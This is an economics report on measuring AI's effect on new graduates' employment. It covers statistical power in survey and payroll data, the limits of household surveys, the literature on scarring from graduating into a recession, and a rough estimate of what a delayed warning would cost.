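Economists usually call a change significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time, which requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true change is exactly that size, only half of all samples will pass the test, because the other half will underestimate it. For 80% of samples to pass, the usual target when planning a study, the true change must be 0.84 standard errors larger. The sum is the minimum detectable effect:

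1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors

With 400 graduates in each survey, unemployment would have to rise by 4.3 points, from 5% to more than 9%, before the surveys would usually confirm an increase. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many people, and detecting a one-point rise would take about 7,500 graduates per survey.

### What the household survey could have shown

Meng and Chen used the CPS to compare 22- to 25-year-olds with 30- to 49-year-olds, in the most exposed fifth of occupations and in all others. For November 2022 to June 2025, their triple difference has a standard error of 0.040. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 0.112 on the logarithmic scale, a relative fall of about 11%. The table shows the chance that a true fall of a given size would have been significant, using that standard error and the larger one for July 2025 to September 2026:

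| True relative fall | Standard error 0.040 | Standard error 0.056 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 15% |
| 10% | 75% | 47% |
| 15% | 98% | 83% |
| 20% | Almost certain | 98% |

The estimate up to June 2025 was −0.018, a fall of about 2%. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a 9% fall to a 6% rise, so the survey data were consistent with both a serious decline and a modest improvement. The estimate for the later period was −0.127, a statistically significant fall of about 12%.

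By then, other sources had already reported a decline:

| Published | Source | Data up to | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | ADP payroll records | July 2025 | 13% |
| April 2026 | Employers' records in the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) | Mid-2025 | 12% |
| November 2026 | CPS | September 2026 | 12% |

The three studies use different age groups and comparisons, so the similar percentages are partly a coincidence. But the household survey did not support the payroll finding until 15 months after that finding was published.

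Noise explains only part of the delay. If the national gap had averaged 13% from late 2022, the CPS would have had a better than 90% chance of detecting it by June 2025. However, the payroll figure measures the gap at the end of the period, while the CPS figure is an average over the whole period. A gap that grew steadily from zero to 13% would average about 6.5%, which the CPS had roughly a 40% chance of detecting. The decline also seems to be larger in the payroll sample than in the country as a whole.

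More interviews would do little to reduce the uncertainty. When Meng and Chen split the period to June 2025 into two halves, the standard errors were 0.044 and 0.043, barely larger than for the whole period. They calculate these errors by reweighting occupations at random 499 times and recording how much the estimate moves, so the errors include changes in individual occupations as well as chance differences in which households took part. When they reweighted households instead, the standard error for the later period fell from 0.056 to 0.040, but only because this method treats the particular mix of occupations as fixed.

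### How firm is the later estimate?

The −0.127 estimate, which uses the Eloundou exposure score, is only just significant, with a p-value of about 0.02. Anthropic's observed-exposure score gives −0.076 (standard error 0.055) and a third measure gives −0.073 (standard error 0.053), neither of which is significant. If AI had no effect and the three tests were independent, the chance that at least one would be significant at the 5% level is 14%. A strict correction for running three tests would require a p-value below 0.017, which the main estimate narrowly misses. In that estimate's favour, Meng and Chen specified both periods in a time-stamped plan before they ran the estimates.

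The result also depends on how the data are combined. The −0.127 comes from adding up all employment in each group, so large occupations count for more. Giving every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight shrinks the estimate to −0.020 (p = 0.33). This method takes logarithms, so it leaves out combinations with no workers in the survey. If a state's only young paralegal in the sample loses her job and nobody replaces her, that combination drops out instead of counting as a loss, which may help explain the smaller estimate. The same change of method barely affects the result from employers' records, which remains at −0.162 nationally.

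Noisy data also exaggerate the effects they detect. With a standard error of 0.056, only estimates more than about 0.110 from zero are significant. If the true figure were −0.080, every significant negative estimate would overstate it by at least a third. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) finds the same weakness in comparisons of employment growth across countries. Even on the most favourable assumptions, the smallest detectable effect was 0.70 percentage points of annual employment growth for each standard deviation of AI hiring, larger than any effect documented for earlier waves of automation. The main estimate was only 0.47 points, and its p-value was either 0.041 or 0.061, depending on how the software adjusted for the number of variables.

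### Very large datasets have errors too

The ADP records cover far more young workers than the CPS, yet the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare about 600 occupations, not individual workers. Young employment in an occupation can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI, and adding more payroll records doesn't average out those changes. The minimum detectable gap is about 10 points, well below the 18 points they found. With their control for education, the standard error rises to 5.3 points and the minimum detectable gap to about 15. If the true gap were 9 points, which is their estimate with that control, the result would be statistically significant only about 40% of the time.

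The LinkedIn profiles used by Frank and colleagues cover 1,258,068 graduates, so the standard error is only about 0.001 standard deviations of the outcome. That is small enough to detect a difference of about half a day in the time taken to find a first job. Because almost any difference is statistically significant in a sample that size, they judge results by magnitude. Measures of how exposed a graduate's education is to AI explain only 0.01% to 0.02% of the variation in first salaries and search times. Bias in which jobs people choose to list is a much larger concern than sampling error.

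### A one-point threshold for unemployment

Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic give a ballpark estimate that their method, applied to workers of all ages, would detect a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point in the most exposed quarter of workers, relative to workers with no exposure. They describe two scenarios it would catch. In a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", unemployment in this group would double from 3% to 6%, as national unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% after 2007. If the most exposed tenth of workers all lost their jobs, unemployment would rise from 3% to 43% in the most exposed quarter and from 4% to 13% nationally.

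A hiring freeze could seriously harm young people and stay far below that threshold. A one-point rise in unemployment among a quarter of the labour force is about 430,000 people, or 0.25 points on the national rate. The fall in exposed employment that Atkinson and Yamco measured among 20- to 24-year-olds would add at most about 0.1 points to that rate. Anthropic's method would also miss a rise equally large in exposed and unexposed occupations, because it measures only the difference between them.

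Meng and Chen repeated the comparison with data to January 2026 in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (2026). Unemployment had risen 0.21 percentage points more in the exposed group than in the comparison group, with a confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.58. An interval that wide implies a detectable change of about half a point, so Anthropic's estimate may be cautious. For young workers alone, the standard error in their other paper is 0.7 points, and the smallest detectable change is about 2 points.

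### What a finding of no effect rules out

A result that is not statistically significant can be consistent with real job losses, though it is often reported as evidence that AI has had no effect. Meng and Chen's companion paper tests how much job loss such results rule out. Its benchmark assumes that employers cut jobs to match every hour AI saves. Workers report that AI saves 1.4% to 2.2% of all working hours. Under the benchmark, employment would be about 3.6% lower in an occupation whose workers use AI for 10% of their hours.

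A re-estimate of the Yale Budget Lab's comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations, using CPS data, has a confidence interval that allows a fall of up to 3.9% in the same occupation. The data therefore cannot rule out that employers had converted all the saved time into job cuts. One version of the calculation ruled this out with 499 simulated samples but not with nearly two million. With a separate survey of occupational employment, the standard error would have to shrink by 51% to 64% to reach the benchmark. That would take four to eight times as much data, if errors fell with its square root.

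These bounds depend on strong assumptions, especially that employment responds in the same way in every occupation. They cover workers of all ages, so they are not specific to graduates. But they show why finding no detectable effect is different from finding no effect.

### The indicators compared

The table gives each threshold on its source's own scale, so a percentage in one row is not directly comparable with points in another. The participation and underemployment figures assume two simple random samples of 1,000 graduates. The lower job-finding figure is a rough conversion of Anthropic's barely significant 14% fall, and the higher one comes from Meng and Chen's standard error, which is about 15% of the normal entry rate.

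| Indicator | Frequency | Publication lag | Age, degree and occupation | Smallest change usually detectable | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payroll employment | Monthly | One to two months | Age and occupation | 10-point gap | Covers mainly large, surviving ADP clients |
| CPS employment | Monthly | About a month | All three | 11–15% relative fall | Non-response, revised weights |
| CPS job-finding rate | Monthly | About a month | All three | 20–42% relative fall | Mistakes in either month's answers |
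| CPS unemployment by exposure | Monthly | About a month | All three, but last occupation only | 0.5–1 point; 2 points for the young | Omits first-time jobseekers |
| CPS participation rate | Monthly | About a month | Age and degree | 5 points | Mixes students with people who gave up |
| Underemployment | Quarterly | Up to two months | All three | 6 points | Depends on what counts as a graduate job |
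| QWI employment and hires | Quarterly | About nine months | Age; industry instead of occupation | Employment 8–11%, hires 5–10% | Exposure estimated from each industry's mix of jobs |
| Job advertisements | Continuous | Days to weeks | Occupation and required degree | Little sampling error | Advertisements with no real vacancy |
| California benefit claims | Monthly | Shorter than most official data | All three, for the last job | Little sampling error | Omits first-time jobseekers |
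| Enrolment | Each term or year | Weeks to a year | Current course, not first degree | Little sampling error | Visa and loan rules |

No source is strong in every column. The payroll records are fast and detailed but don't include degrees, so they can't identify graduates. The QWI are the most precise official source on young people's hiring, but a fall in hiring this December would not appear in them until about autumn 2027. The CPS records everything an analyst would want to know about a graduate, but it surveys too few graduates.

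### Summer peaks and a missing October

Some errors, such as mistaking a seasonal peak for a lasting rise, don't shrink as the sample grows. The summer peak in graduate unemployment is about twice Anthropic's threshold. Comparing each summer with earlier ones, as Fairlie and Wu did, avoids this error but leaves only three useful months a year. If employers cut their graduate intake in September, the affected class wouldn't start looking for work until the following June.

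The federal government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025 left a permanent gap in the Current Population Survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports in *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* that interviewers never collected the October data and that the September figures came out more than six weeks late. October 2025 is the only month missing since the public monthly series began in January 1976, as Renae Rodgers notes in *A Missing Piece*. Year-on-year comparisons are therefore impossible for both October 2025 and October 2026. Rodgers also expects that answers to the annual October questions on school enrolment are lost for 2025. Those answers would have helped to show whether graduates who left the labour force had gone back to university.

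The shutdown also made the November 2025 estimate less precise. Before it, the national unemployment rate had to move 0.21 percentage points for BLS to call the change significant at the 90% level, and in November it had to move 0.26 points. Most of the increase came from comparing figures two months apart, and the rest came from changes in weighting and fewer responses. Detecting a change reliably requires a larger move, about 0.36 points under pre-shutdown conditions at the 80% power and 5% significance level used here.

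### Households that don't answer

The CPS response rate fell from 90% in 2013 to below 70% by 2024, according to *More than Missing Data* (Miller and Pitts, 2026), an Atlanta Fed analysis. It reached a record low of 64.0% in November 2025, after averaging 68.4% over the preceding year. A drop from 90% to 68.4% leaves about a quarter fewer responding households, which raises standard errors by about 15%. Miller and Pitts cite an estimate that analysts now need two months of data to measure unemployment as precisely as they once could with one. BLS's *CPS Response Rates* (2026) says that the estimates remain reliable, but that a continued decline would gradually make the survey less able to detect change, especially in small groups.

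Precision could get worse in 2027. In the first four surveys after the shutdown, Miller and Pitts found that response rates among newly enrolled households were below trend in 12 of 13 cases. Unusually high response rates among households that had joined earlier kept the overall rate up, but the last of those households will leave the survey by January 2027. BLS and the Census Bureau plan to let people answer online from 2027, though the US Government Accountability Office reports that funding constraints may delay fully introducing this option.

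Missing answers are a bigger problem if the people who stop answering differ from those who continue. Miller and Pitts cite research showing that people who are unemployed or outside the labour force are more likely to drop out of the survey. If 60 of 1,000 graduates in the labour force are unemployed, the unemployment rate is 6%. If 10% of the employed and 20% of the unemployed then stop answering, 846 employed and 48 unemployed people remain, and the measured rate is 5.4%. More interviews with the same pattern of refusals would not correct this. However, BLS cautions that response rates are a poor guide to the size of this bias, so a low response rate does not prove that the unemployment figures are wrong.

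### Revised population weights

The CPS weights each respondent to represent thousands of people, based on the Census Bureau's estimates of the population by age, sex and other characteristics. BLS normally introduces new estimates every January, which can make measured employment jump between December and January even if nobody has changed jobs. In 2026 the shutdown delayed the revision, so BLS first published January figures based on the old estimates, then replaced those figures in March.

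A triple difference removes most of this problem, because an upward revision to the number of 23-year-olds raises employment in exposed and other jobs alike. The problem returns if the additional people work mainly in one kind of job. For example, a revision that raised young employment by 1% in exposed jobs and 4% in others would create a 3% relative fall in exposed jobs.

Meng and Chen checked their main estimate of −0.127 for July 2025 to September 2026 in several ways. Ignoring the weights gives −0.112, and fixing them to the 2024 mix of ages and sexes gives −0.129, both close to the main estimate. But removing unusual December-to-January jumps gives −0.147 with a standard error of 0.145. Each jump is itself a noisy estimate, so subtracting several adds more uncertainty than the bias it removes. With a standard error that large, only a relative fall of about a third or more would usually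 be statistically significant.

### Five indicators, three false alarms a year

Watching more indicators raises the chance of catching a real decline, but also the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a statistics office tests five indicators every month for a harmful change, at the 5% level, in a year when nothing is happening:

5 indicators × 12 months × 0.05 = 3 false alarms a year

If the tests are independent, the chance of getting through the year without a false alarm is only about 5%. The usual significance test detects improvements as well as declines, so about half of the three false alarms expected on average would be false signs of improvement, unless the office tests only for declines. The average is still three if the indicators are related, but the false alarms then come in clusters, which makes them more convincing. CPS unemployment, participation and job-finding rates all come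 from the same households, so one unrepresentative sample can move all three rates.

Dividing the 5% significance level by all 60 tests would keep the chance of any false alarm in the year to about 5%, but it would raise the minimum detectable effect from 2.8 to about 4.2 standard errors. The smallest detectable fall in Meng and Chen's earlier CPS comparison would go from 11% to about 15%, so the CPS, already a slow source, would take even longer to confirm a fall.

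### Waiting for the signal to last

Ignoring a signal unless it persists also reduces false alarms. About three-quarters of CPS households in one month are also surveyed the next, so a chance result tends to repeat itself. Three false results in a row are therefore more likely than the 1 in 8,000 (0.05³) expected if months were independent. None of the households interviewed in one month are interviewed four months later, so a decline seen in both June and October comes from different people and is much better evidence than one seen in June, July and August.

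Requiring a decline to appear in three consecutive months makes a real decline harder to detect. If the office has an 80% chance of detecting it in any one month, and the months are independent, the chance of detecting it in all three is 51%. Waiting also doesn't remove bias. A population revision that shifts the figures in January will still affect them in May, and a survey that misses unemployed people will miss them every month.

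### Requiring independent sources to agree

Requiring two sources to agree guards against errors that persist in one of them. If two independent sources each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, both will raise one in the same month 0.25% of the time, or about once in 33 years of monthly tests. Accepting agreement between any two of five such sources would produce a false alarm about once every four years. Requiring two particular sources to agree also misses more real declines, since two sources that each detect a decline 80% of the time will both detect it only 64% of the time.

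The sources need to have different weaknesses. Payroll records and the CPS are a good pair because a change in ADP's clients doesn't affect which households answer a survey. Payroll records and the QWI also work well together, although some employers appear in both. Two indicators from the CPS are not a suitable pair because they share the survey's weaknesses. A fall in computing enrolment that may be a reaction to the payroll news doesn't count as separate confirmation either.

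A rule requiring payroll and government employment records to agree would have triggered a warning in April 2026, when Tucker published the QWI results. That was eight months after the payroll study and seven months before Meng and Chen's CPS estimate. However, all three studies rank jobs by much the same exposure scores, and the highest-scoring jobs are also the most open to remote work. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the decline is a quirk of one dataset, but it is not further evidence that AI is the cause.

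## What do people who graduate into a bad labour market lose?

A fall in graduate hiring can go unconfirmed for a year or more, and how much that delay matters depends partly on how long a bad start affects a career. Economists call the lasting loss scarring, and they have measured it mostly in recessions. People who graduated into a large recession typically earned about 10% less in their first year than they otherwise would have, and most caught up within ten years. Some never did, and researchers disagree about who they are. Recessions are an imperfect guide to AI, which may reduce hiring permanently and in some of the best-paid fields.

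### Comparing lucky and unlucky classes

To estimate scarring, researchers compare people who graduated when unemployment was high with people who graduated when it was low, and follow both groups for years. Other things can also change between graduating classes, so most studies compare regions too, using the same kind of difference-in-differences that economists use to study AI exposure. If first-year pay falls 7% in a province where unemployment has risen five points, and rises 2% in one where unemployment has not changed, the estimated loss is 9 percentage points, or 1.8 for each point of unemployment. Repeating the calculation with pay five and ten years after graduation shows how quickly the gap closes.

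Students can distort this comparison by choosing when to graduate. If those with well-off parents stay at university for another year to avoid a slump, the class that enters the slump will contain more people who would have earned less anyway. The usual remedy is to use the year a student would normally have finished, regardless of when she did. In *The long-term labor market consequences of graduating from college*, Kahn (2010) predicted that year from date of birth. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) predicted it from the year a student started and the usual length of the degree. In their Canadian data the correction made almost no difference, and the first-year earnings loss was 1.8% per percentage point of unemployment either way.

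People can also move to a region with more jobs. Schwandt and von Wachter, in *Unlucky Cohorts* (2019), deal with both problems by giving everyone born in the same state and year the same unemployment rate, an average weighted by where such people usually live and when they usually start work. Suppose 80% of people born in a state stay there and 20% move to a second state, and that half start work at 18 and half at 22. If unemployment at those two ages was 8% and 6% in the home state, and 6% and 4% in the other, the average is:

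0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 5% = 6.6%

No individual's decision to move or delay affects this figure. The researchers' results were much the same with it as without it.

These corrections account for when people leave education, but not for people who went to university only because they couldn't find a job at 18.

### How large the losses are

Kahn followed white men who graduated from US colleges between 1979 and 1989 and found wage losses throughout the two decades she studied. Each extra percentage point of unemployment initially cut wages by 6% to 7%, according to The American Prospect, and the loss was still about 2.5% after fifteen years, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *When the bad times roll*. Later studies have found much smaller effects. Kahn's survey was small, and Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest her results reflect the unusually deep recession of the early 1980s.

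Oreopoulos and colleagues had far more data. They linked records of about 70% of Canadian university students and graduates from 1976 to 1995 to tax returns and employers' payrolls, and studied the men. They also predicted each man's earnings from his university, subject and length of study, so they could compare graduates with good and poor prospects. The table shows the effect of a typical Canadian recession, which raised youth unemployment by five points. The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages at this size:

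| Graduates, by predicted earnings | First two years | Years 4–5 | Years 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −9.2 | −4.5 | −2.1 |
| Top fifth | −7.4 | −2.1 | −1.2 |
| Middle fifth | −11.6 | −6.2 | −2.0 |
| Bottom fifth | −13.9 | −8.4 | −8.1 |

The average loss halves in about five years and is nearly gone after ten. But graduates in the bottom fifth recovered less than half of their initial loss, and the gap hardly changed between the fifth and tenth years.

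US studies give similar first-year figures for a whole recession. In *Cashier or consultant?*, Altonji, Kahn and Speer (2016) found that a large recession cut initial earnings by 10% for people who graduated between 1974 and 2011, because fewer worked full-time and those in work earned lower wages. Graduates in high-paying majors lost less, so recessions widened the pay gap between subjects. Schwandt and von Wachter studied people who started work between 1976 and 2015, including those without degrees, and also found that the less advantaged had the largest and most persistent losses, which extra government support only partly offset.

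Estimates per point of unemployment are harder to compare. The Canadian study uses the unemployment rate of 15- to 24-year-olds, which rises and falls more than the overall rate used in the US studies, so a one-point rise in it is a smaller shock. Some studies measure annual earnings, which fall when people work fewer hours, while others measure hourly wages. Rothstein (2020), in *The Lost Generation?*, found that each point of unemployment at entry cut US graduates' hourly wages by 1.1% at ages 22 to 23 and 0.4% at 26 to 29, with no detectable effect by 30 to 31.

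### Effects on employment and health

Wages recover, but Rothstein found that employment doesn't fully recover. He used the Current Population Survey to follow graduates up to the age of 40. A class that started work when national unemployment was one percentage point higher had an employment rate about 0.07 percentage points lower throughout the ages he studied, on top of larger losses in the first few years. After a recession that raised unemployment by five points, this lasting loss would mean three or four fewer people in every 1,000 working at any time.

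The larger early losses may reflect the weak economy at the time rather than lasting scars from graduating into it. Young people's employment falls more than older people's when the economy is weak, and people who graduate into a slump usually spend the next few years in one. When Rothstein accounted for young people's greater sensitivity to current conditions, most of the early effect of entry conditions on employment disappeared. The effect on wages remained, which is better evidence of scarring.

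A bad start may also affect health. In a later paper, *Socio-Economic Decline and Death*, Schwandt and von Wachter (2020) found that people who came of age during the recession of the early 1980s had higher death rates from their late thirties. The increase grew until age 50, and they trace it to causes linked to behaviour, such as heart disease and lung cancer. The result covers young people in general, so it doesn't show how much of the added risk applies to graduates. Researchers would have to wait fifteen years or more to look for a similar effect among today's graduates.

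### How a bad start turns into lower pay

In Canada, graduates who entered a weak labour market did not spend much longer out of work. They earned less mainly because they started at worse employers, which were smaller and paid everyone less. Oreopoulos and colleagues estimate that worse employers explain 40% to 50% of the loss, and that the first employer alone explains about half. The second estimate could be too high if the best firms become choosier in recessions, because part of the apparent advantage of starting at a good firm would then come from the ability of the people it hired.

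Most of these graduates recovered by changing jobs. For the first four or five years, they switched employers more often than people who graduated in better years, and moved to better-paying firms. After that, the pay gap closed more slowly, through raises at the same firm. Within four years, graduates in the top fifth worked for employers as good as those of people who graduated in better years, but those in the bottom fifth changed employers little more than usual and stayed at lower-paying firms.

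Oreopoulos and colleagues explain the difference with a model in which changing jobs becomes harder with age, as people marry, buy homes and learn skills that are useful only to their current employer. Someone who gets a good offer every year will reach a good firm before then, but someone who gets one every four years may settle down first and stop looking, so a short slump can cause a permanent loss. In the model, a larger initial shock makes that more likely.

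Kahn's results are consistent with the same explanation. Her graduates who entered a bad labour market stayed with their employers slightly longer than others, and their losses lasted much longer than those in Canada.

Evidence that graduates get stuck in the wrong occupation is mixed. Kahn found that people who graduated into bad labour markets worked in lower-level occupations. But in a 2013 draft of their paper, Altonji and colleagues found that such graduates worked in occupations with much the same pay and skill level as those of other graduates. The Canadian findings suggest that they could still earn less by working at lower-paying firms, since a junior accountant at a small, low-paying firm has the same occupation as one at a large audit firm.

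Lost training is harder to measure than lost pay, and the clearest evidence comes from a narrow group, Stanford MBA graduates. In *The Making of an Investment Banker*, Oyer (2008) found that each class contained many more people who could have become investment bankers than did, and that chance played a large part in who started in banking. Young bankers seemed to build skills specific to their industry or tasks, which someone who started elsewhere would lack. According to the 2013 draft, Oyer found that students who graduated into a weak economy earned less over the long term almost entirely because fewer of them started in finance.

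### Students who enrolled because jobs were scarce

Pavlova (2026), in *Graduates in a Cycle*, argues that these studies combine students who would have gone to college anyway with students who enrolled because they couldn't find work in a recession. The second group may be more vulnerable to a bad job market at graduation if they have weaker grades and fewer family contacts. Pavlova therefore separates classes by the national unemployment rate when they were 18, then measures the effect of unemployment at graduation within each set of classes. Her CPS data cover US men with bachelor's degrees who turned 22 between 1976 and 2018.

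The table shows the percentage change in annual earnings for each point of state unemployment at graduation, with standard errors in brackets:

| Years since graduation | Aged 18 when unemployment was high | Aged 18 when unemployment was low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.8 (0.9) | −1.7 (0.7) |
| 3 | −2.1 (0.6) | −0.4 (0.4) |
| 7 | −1.3 (0.5) | +0.4 (0.3) |

A recession that raised unemployment by four percentage points would cost the first group about 11% of first-year earnings and the second about 7%. The second group's loss is no longer detectable by the third year. Pavlova concludes that scarring is serious and lasts more than a decade for marginal students (those who enrolled because jobs were scarce), but is smaller and shorter for everyone else than economists thought.

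The difference in how long the losses last is well supported. The 1.7-point gaps between the two groups in years three and seven are each more than twice their standard errors. The first-year gap is 1.1 points, with a standard error of about the same size, so it could be due to chance. The claim that losses last more than a decade goes slightly beyond the data, which stop ten years after graduation.

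Pavlova also shows that recessions change who enrols. For each extra percentage point of unemployment, the share of new male students with a high school average of A− or better fell by 0.6 percentage points, and the share with C+ or worse rose by 0.4. Enrolment rose at less selective colleges but not at the most selective ones. Graduates who had started college in a recession were also more likely to have mothers with no education beyond high school. Among graduates with such mothers, each point of unemployment at graduation cut first-year earnings by 5.5% if they had enrolled in bad times, but had no clear effect if they had enrolled in good times. That result relies on fewer than 4,000 observations, and the loss had disappeared by the seventh year, so it doesn't explain the long-lasting losses in the table.

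These changes in who enrols look too small to explain the whole difference between the groups. Suppose that 5% of graduates in the classes that enrolled in bad times would not otherwise have gone to college. That is generous, since Pavlova finds that each point of unemployment raised enrolment outside the most selective colleges by only about 0.5%. If the other 95% lost 0.4% per point in the third year, like classes that enrolled in good times, the marginal 5% would have to lose enough to bring the class average to 2.1%:

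(2.1% − 0.95 × 0.4%) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 34%

Each of them would have to lose about a third of their earnings for every point of unemployment, which isn't plausible. Something must also have hurt students who would have enrolled anyway. For example, parents may have lost income while their children were studying, leaving the students with more debt and less time to look for a good job.

Other findings support this. Rothstein notes that US enrolment surged after 2008 without a similar surge in bachelor's degrees, perhaps because many of the extra students went to community colleges. Oreopoulos and colleagues removed every difference between graduating classes that was common to the whole of Canada, which would include most national changes in who enrolled, and still found that the average loss took about ten years to fade. The 2013 draft by Altonji and colleagues cites evidence that students choose better-paid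 subjects when the economy is weak, which should raise the later earnings of classes that studied through a recession.

Pavlova's second method, a Heckman model, gives a similar result to her first. It estimates how likely each person was to get a degree and adjusts earnings for that. The adjusted losses fade in about four years. However, the model depends on unemployment at 18 having a clear effect on who gets a degree, and that effect is barely detectable in her data. Pavlova relies more on the simple split.

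Her work is therefore strong evidence that losses last much longer for some classes than for others, but weaker evidence that marginal students are the reason. If her pattern holds, the prospects of today's graduates would depend on when they enrolled. People who turned 22 in 2026 were 18 in 2022, when jobs were plentiful, so their losses would fade quickly. Losses would last longer for people who turned 22 in 2024, because they were 18 in 2020, at the height of the pandemic.

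### The years after graduation

Pavlova's other main finding matters more for a long hiring freeze. She argues that the unemployment rate in the year of graduation is a poor measure of a bad start, so she adds the rates for that year and the next two. Suppose two classes both graduate when unemployment is 6%. If the first then faces 8% and 9%, its total is 23, and if the second faces 5% and 4%, its total is 15. Earlier studies that looked only at the graduation year would treat the two classes as equally unlucky.

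Three years after graduation, each extra point in this total cut earnings by 1.1% for classes that had enrolled in bad times and by 0.5% for those that had enrolled in good times, although the difference could be due to chance. The first class would therefore earn 4% to 9% less than the second. When Pavlova included the graduation-year rate and the average of the next two years separately, only the later average was clearly linked to lower earnings.

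Oreopoulos and colleagues found that unemployment two or three years into a career did much less harm than unemployment at the start. Their finding appears to conflict with Pavlova's partly because they count the first year after graduation as part of the start, while Pavlova counts it as part of what follows. Both results are consistent with the first full year of work being especially important.

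### Why AI could be different from a recession

Graduates recover from recessions because employers start hiring again. Canadian graduates moved to better firms in their first five years, but such firms may have few openings if AI permanently reduces the number of junior posts. Even without AI, this route may be slower than it was, because US employers are already hiring less and fewer workers are changing jobs.

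Pavlova's estimates give a rough idea of how much the length of a shock could matter. Suppose a recession raises unemployment by four points in the graduation year and two points in the next, and unemployment then returns to normal. That adds six points to the three-year total. A shock that keeps unemployment four points higher in all three years adds twelve, so the predicted loss three years after graduation doubles, from 3–7% to 6–13%. The estimates come from recessions that ended, so they can't show what would happen if the shock never ended.

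Rothstein found that, from about the class of 2005, each new class of graduates was less likely to have a job than its predecessors, after allowing for age and the state of the economy. Scarring could account for only about half of the shortfall among those who started work between 2009 and 2012. It could not explain why people who entered a strong job market in 2017 had employment rates 4.4 to 5.0 percentage points below the earlier trend. Wages among those in work did not show the same decline. Rothstein had only a few years of data on the newest classes and did not identify a cause, but he suggests that established workers had become better protected than newcomers. The decline began long before generative AI, so it may account for part of any shortfall among today's graduates.

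The closest international precedent for a long hiring freeze is Japan's "employment ice age", when companies cut their graduate intake for about ten years after the country's asset bubble burst in the early 1990s. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite Genda, Kondo and Ohta's comparison of Japanese and US graduates as evidence that a bad start has lasting effects. But large Japanese firms traditionally recruit most of their graduates once a year, straight from university, so missing that round probably does more harm in Japan than it would in the US.

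Recessions have usually hurt graduates of low-paying majors most, but the majors most exposed to AI tend to be the best paid. Graduates of high-paying majors had already lost some of their protection from recessions before generative AI. Altonji and colleagues found that losses in the Great Recession of 2007–2009 were spread more evenly across majors than before. The losses were also much larger than past patterns predicted, partly because demand for graduates had become more than twice as sensitive to the business cycle. If AI eliminates entry-level jobs in finance and software, graduates in those fields may take jobs that other graduates would have had, so some of the harm could fall on people whose own subjects are hardly exposed to AI.

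How many kinds of job a degree leads to may matter as much as how well it pays. The 2013 draft measures this with a Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares of a major's graduates in each occupation. If 80% of graduates enter one occupation and 20% another, the index is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they divide equally among five occupations, it is 0.20. Majors with a high index fared worse in recessions. Accounting was the second most concentrated major in the data, and political science was among the least. AI can also do much of the work that accounting leads to. A shock to a single occupation such as accounting should widen the gap between these majors more than a recession does, because accounting graduates would lose their main option while political science graduates would keep most of theirs.

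Oyer's bankers are a better model for such a shock than a general recession, because their losses came from missing a single industry. They also show that highly qualified people can suffer lasting losses. Missing banking was costly because established bankers continued to earn far more than other graduates. So far AI resembles this case, since older workers in exposed jobs have mostly kept their jobs and pay. If AI later reduces pay for experienced analysts and programmers too, the gap between lucky and unlucky graduating classes will shrink. Estimates of scarring would then be smaller even though everyone in the occupation was worse off.

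Scarring estimates also use unemployment to measure how bad a labour market is, which works poorly for a hiring freeze. The fall in exposed employment among 20- to 24-year-olds could have added at most about 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate. On Pavlova's larger first-year estimate, a rise of that size would cut the average graduate's earnings by 0.3%. Even if one-fifth of graduates bore the entire loss, their earnings would fall by only 1.4%. Orr and colleagues found that initial earnings fell 13% among graduates of the most exposed majors. Some of that fall may have causes other than AI, but multiplying a small rise in unemployment by a recession estimate would still understate the harm to the graduates affected.

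Students have more reason to adjust to a permanent shock than to a recession, which could reduce the damage. They have little reason to abandon accounting over a slump that will probably end before they graduate, but they do if the jobs are not coming back. Later classes can choose other subjects, and universities can change what they teach. Students partway through a degree and recent graduates have much less chance to adjust, so the first few classes to face a lasting freeze could lose more than later ones.

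## What would a late warning cost?

The cost depends on how many graduates a hiring freeze harms, how long their losses last, and how much of the loss anyone could have prevented. For a warning that arrives one year late:

cost = graduates in the class × share affected × discounted sum of each person's yearly earnings losses × part of the loss that timely action could prevent

The first three terms give the total loss to one graduating class. The last term keeps only the part of that loss that depends on the warning, since an early warning saves nothing if nobody can act on it. Discounting gives later losses less weight than immediate ones.

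### The loss to one class

US colleges award about 2 million bachelor's degrees a year. Suppose a fifth of these graduates, 400,000 people, took the majors most exposed to AI and would normally start on $60,000. These are round figures, and the one-fifth share is the least certain. Orr and colleagues found that initial earnings fell 13% among graduates of the most exposed majors, which would be a loss of $7,800 each.

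Nobody knows yet how quickly that loss will fade, so the two cases below use Pavlova's estimates for recessions. In the high case, the loss shrinks as it did for classes that enrolled when unemployment was high, to 75% of its first-year size by year three and 46% by year seven, and the trend continues to year ten, when the calculation stops. In the low case, the loss shrinks as it did for classes that enrolled when jobs were plentiful, to 24% by year three and zero after that. Both cases assume that pay grows 3% a year with experience and discount future losses by 3% a year. These cancel out, so each year's loss is a percentage of $60,000.

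| | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in year 1 | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| Loss in year 3 | 9.8% | 3.1% |
| Loss in year 7 | 6.0% | None |
| Loss in year 10 | 3.3% | None |
| Sum over all years | 76% of starting pay | 24% of starting pay |
| Loss per graduate | $45,800 | $14,500 |
| Loss to 400,000 graduates | $18.3 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Cost of a year's delay, if timely action could prevent 10% | $1.8 billion | $0.6 billion |

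An estimate based on unemployment would be far lower. The freeze probably added no more than 0.1 percentage points to the national rate. Applying Pavlova's estimates to a rise of that size gives a loss for the whole class of $0.4 billion in the low case and $2.0 billion in the high case, before allowing for how much was preventable.

All these figures measure what graduates lose, not what the economy loses. If an audit firm uses AI in place of two trainees, the firm or its customers keep some of the money the trainees would have earned. But in a recession, the work usually doesn't get done.

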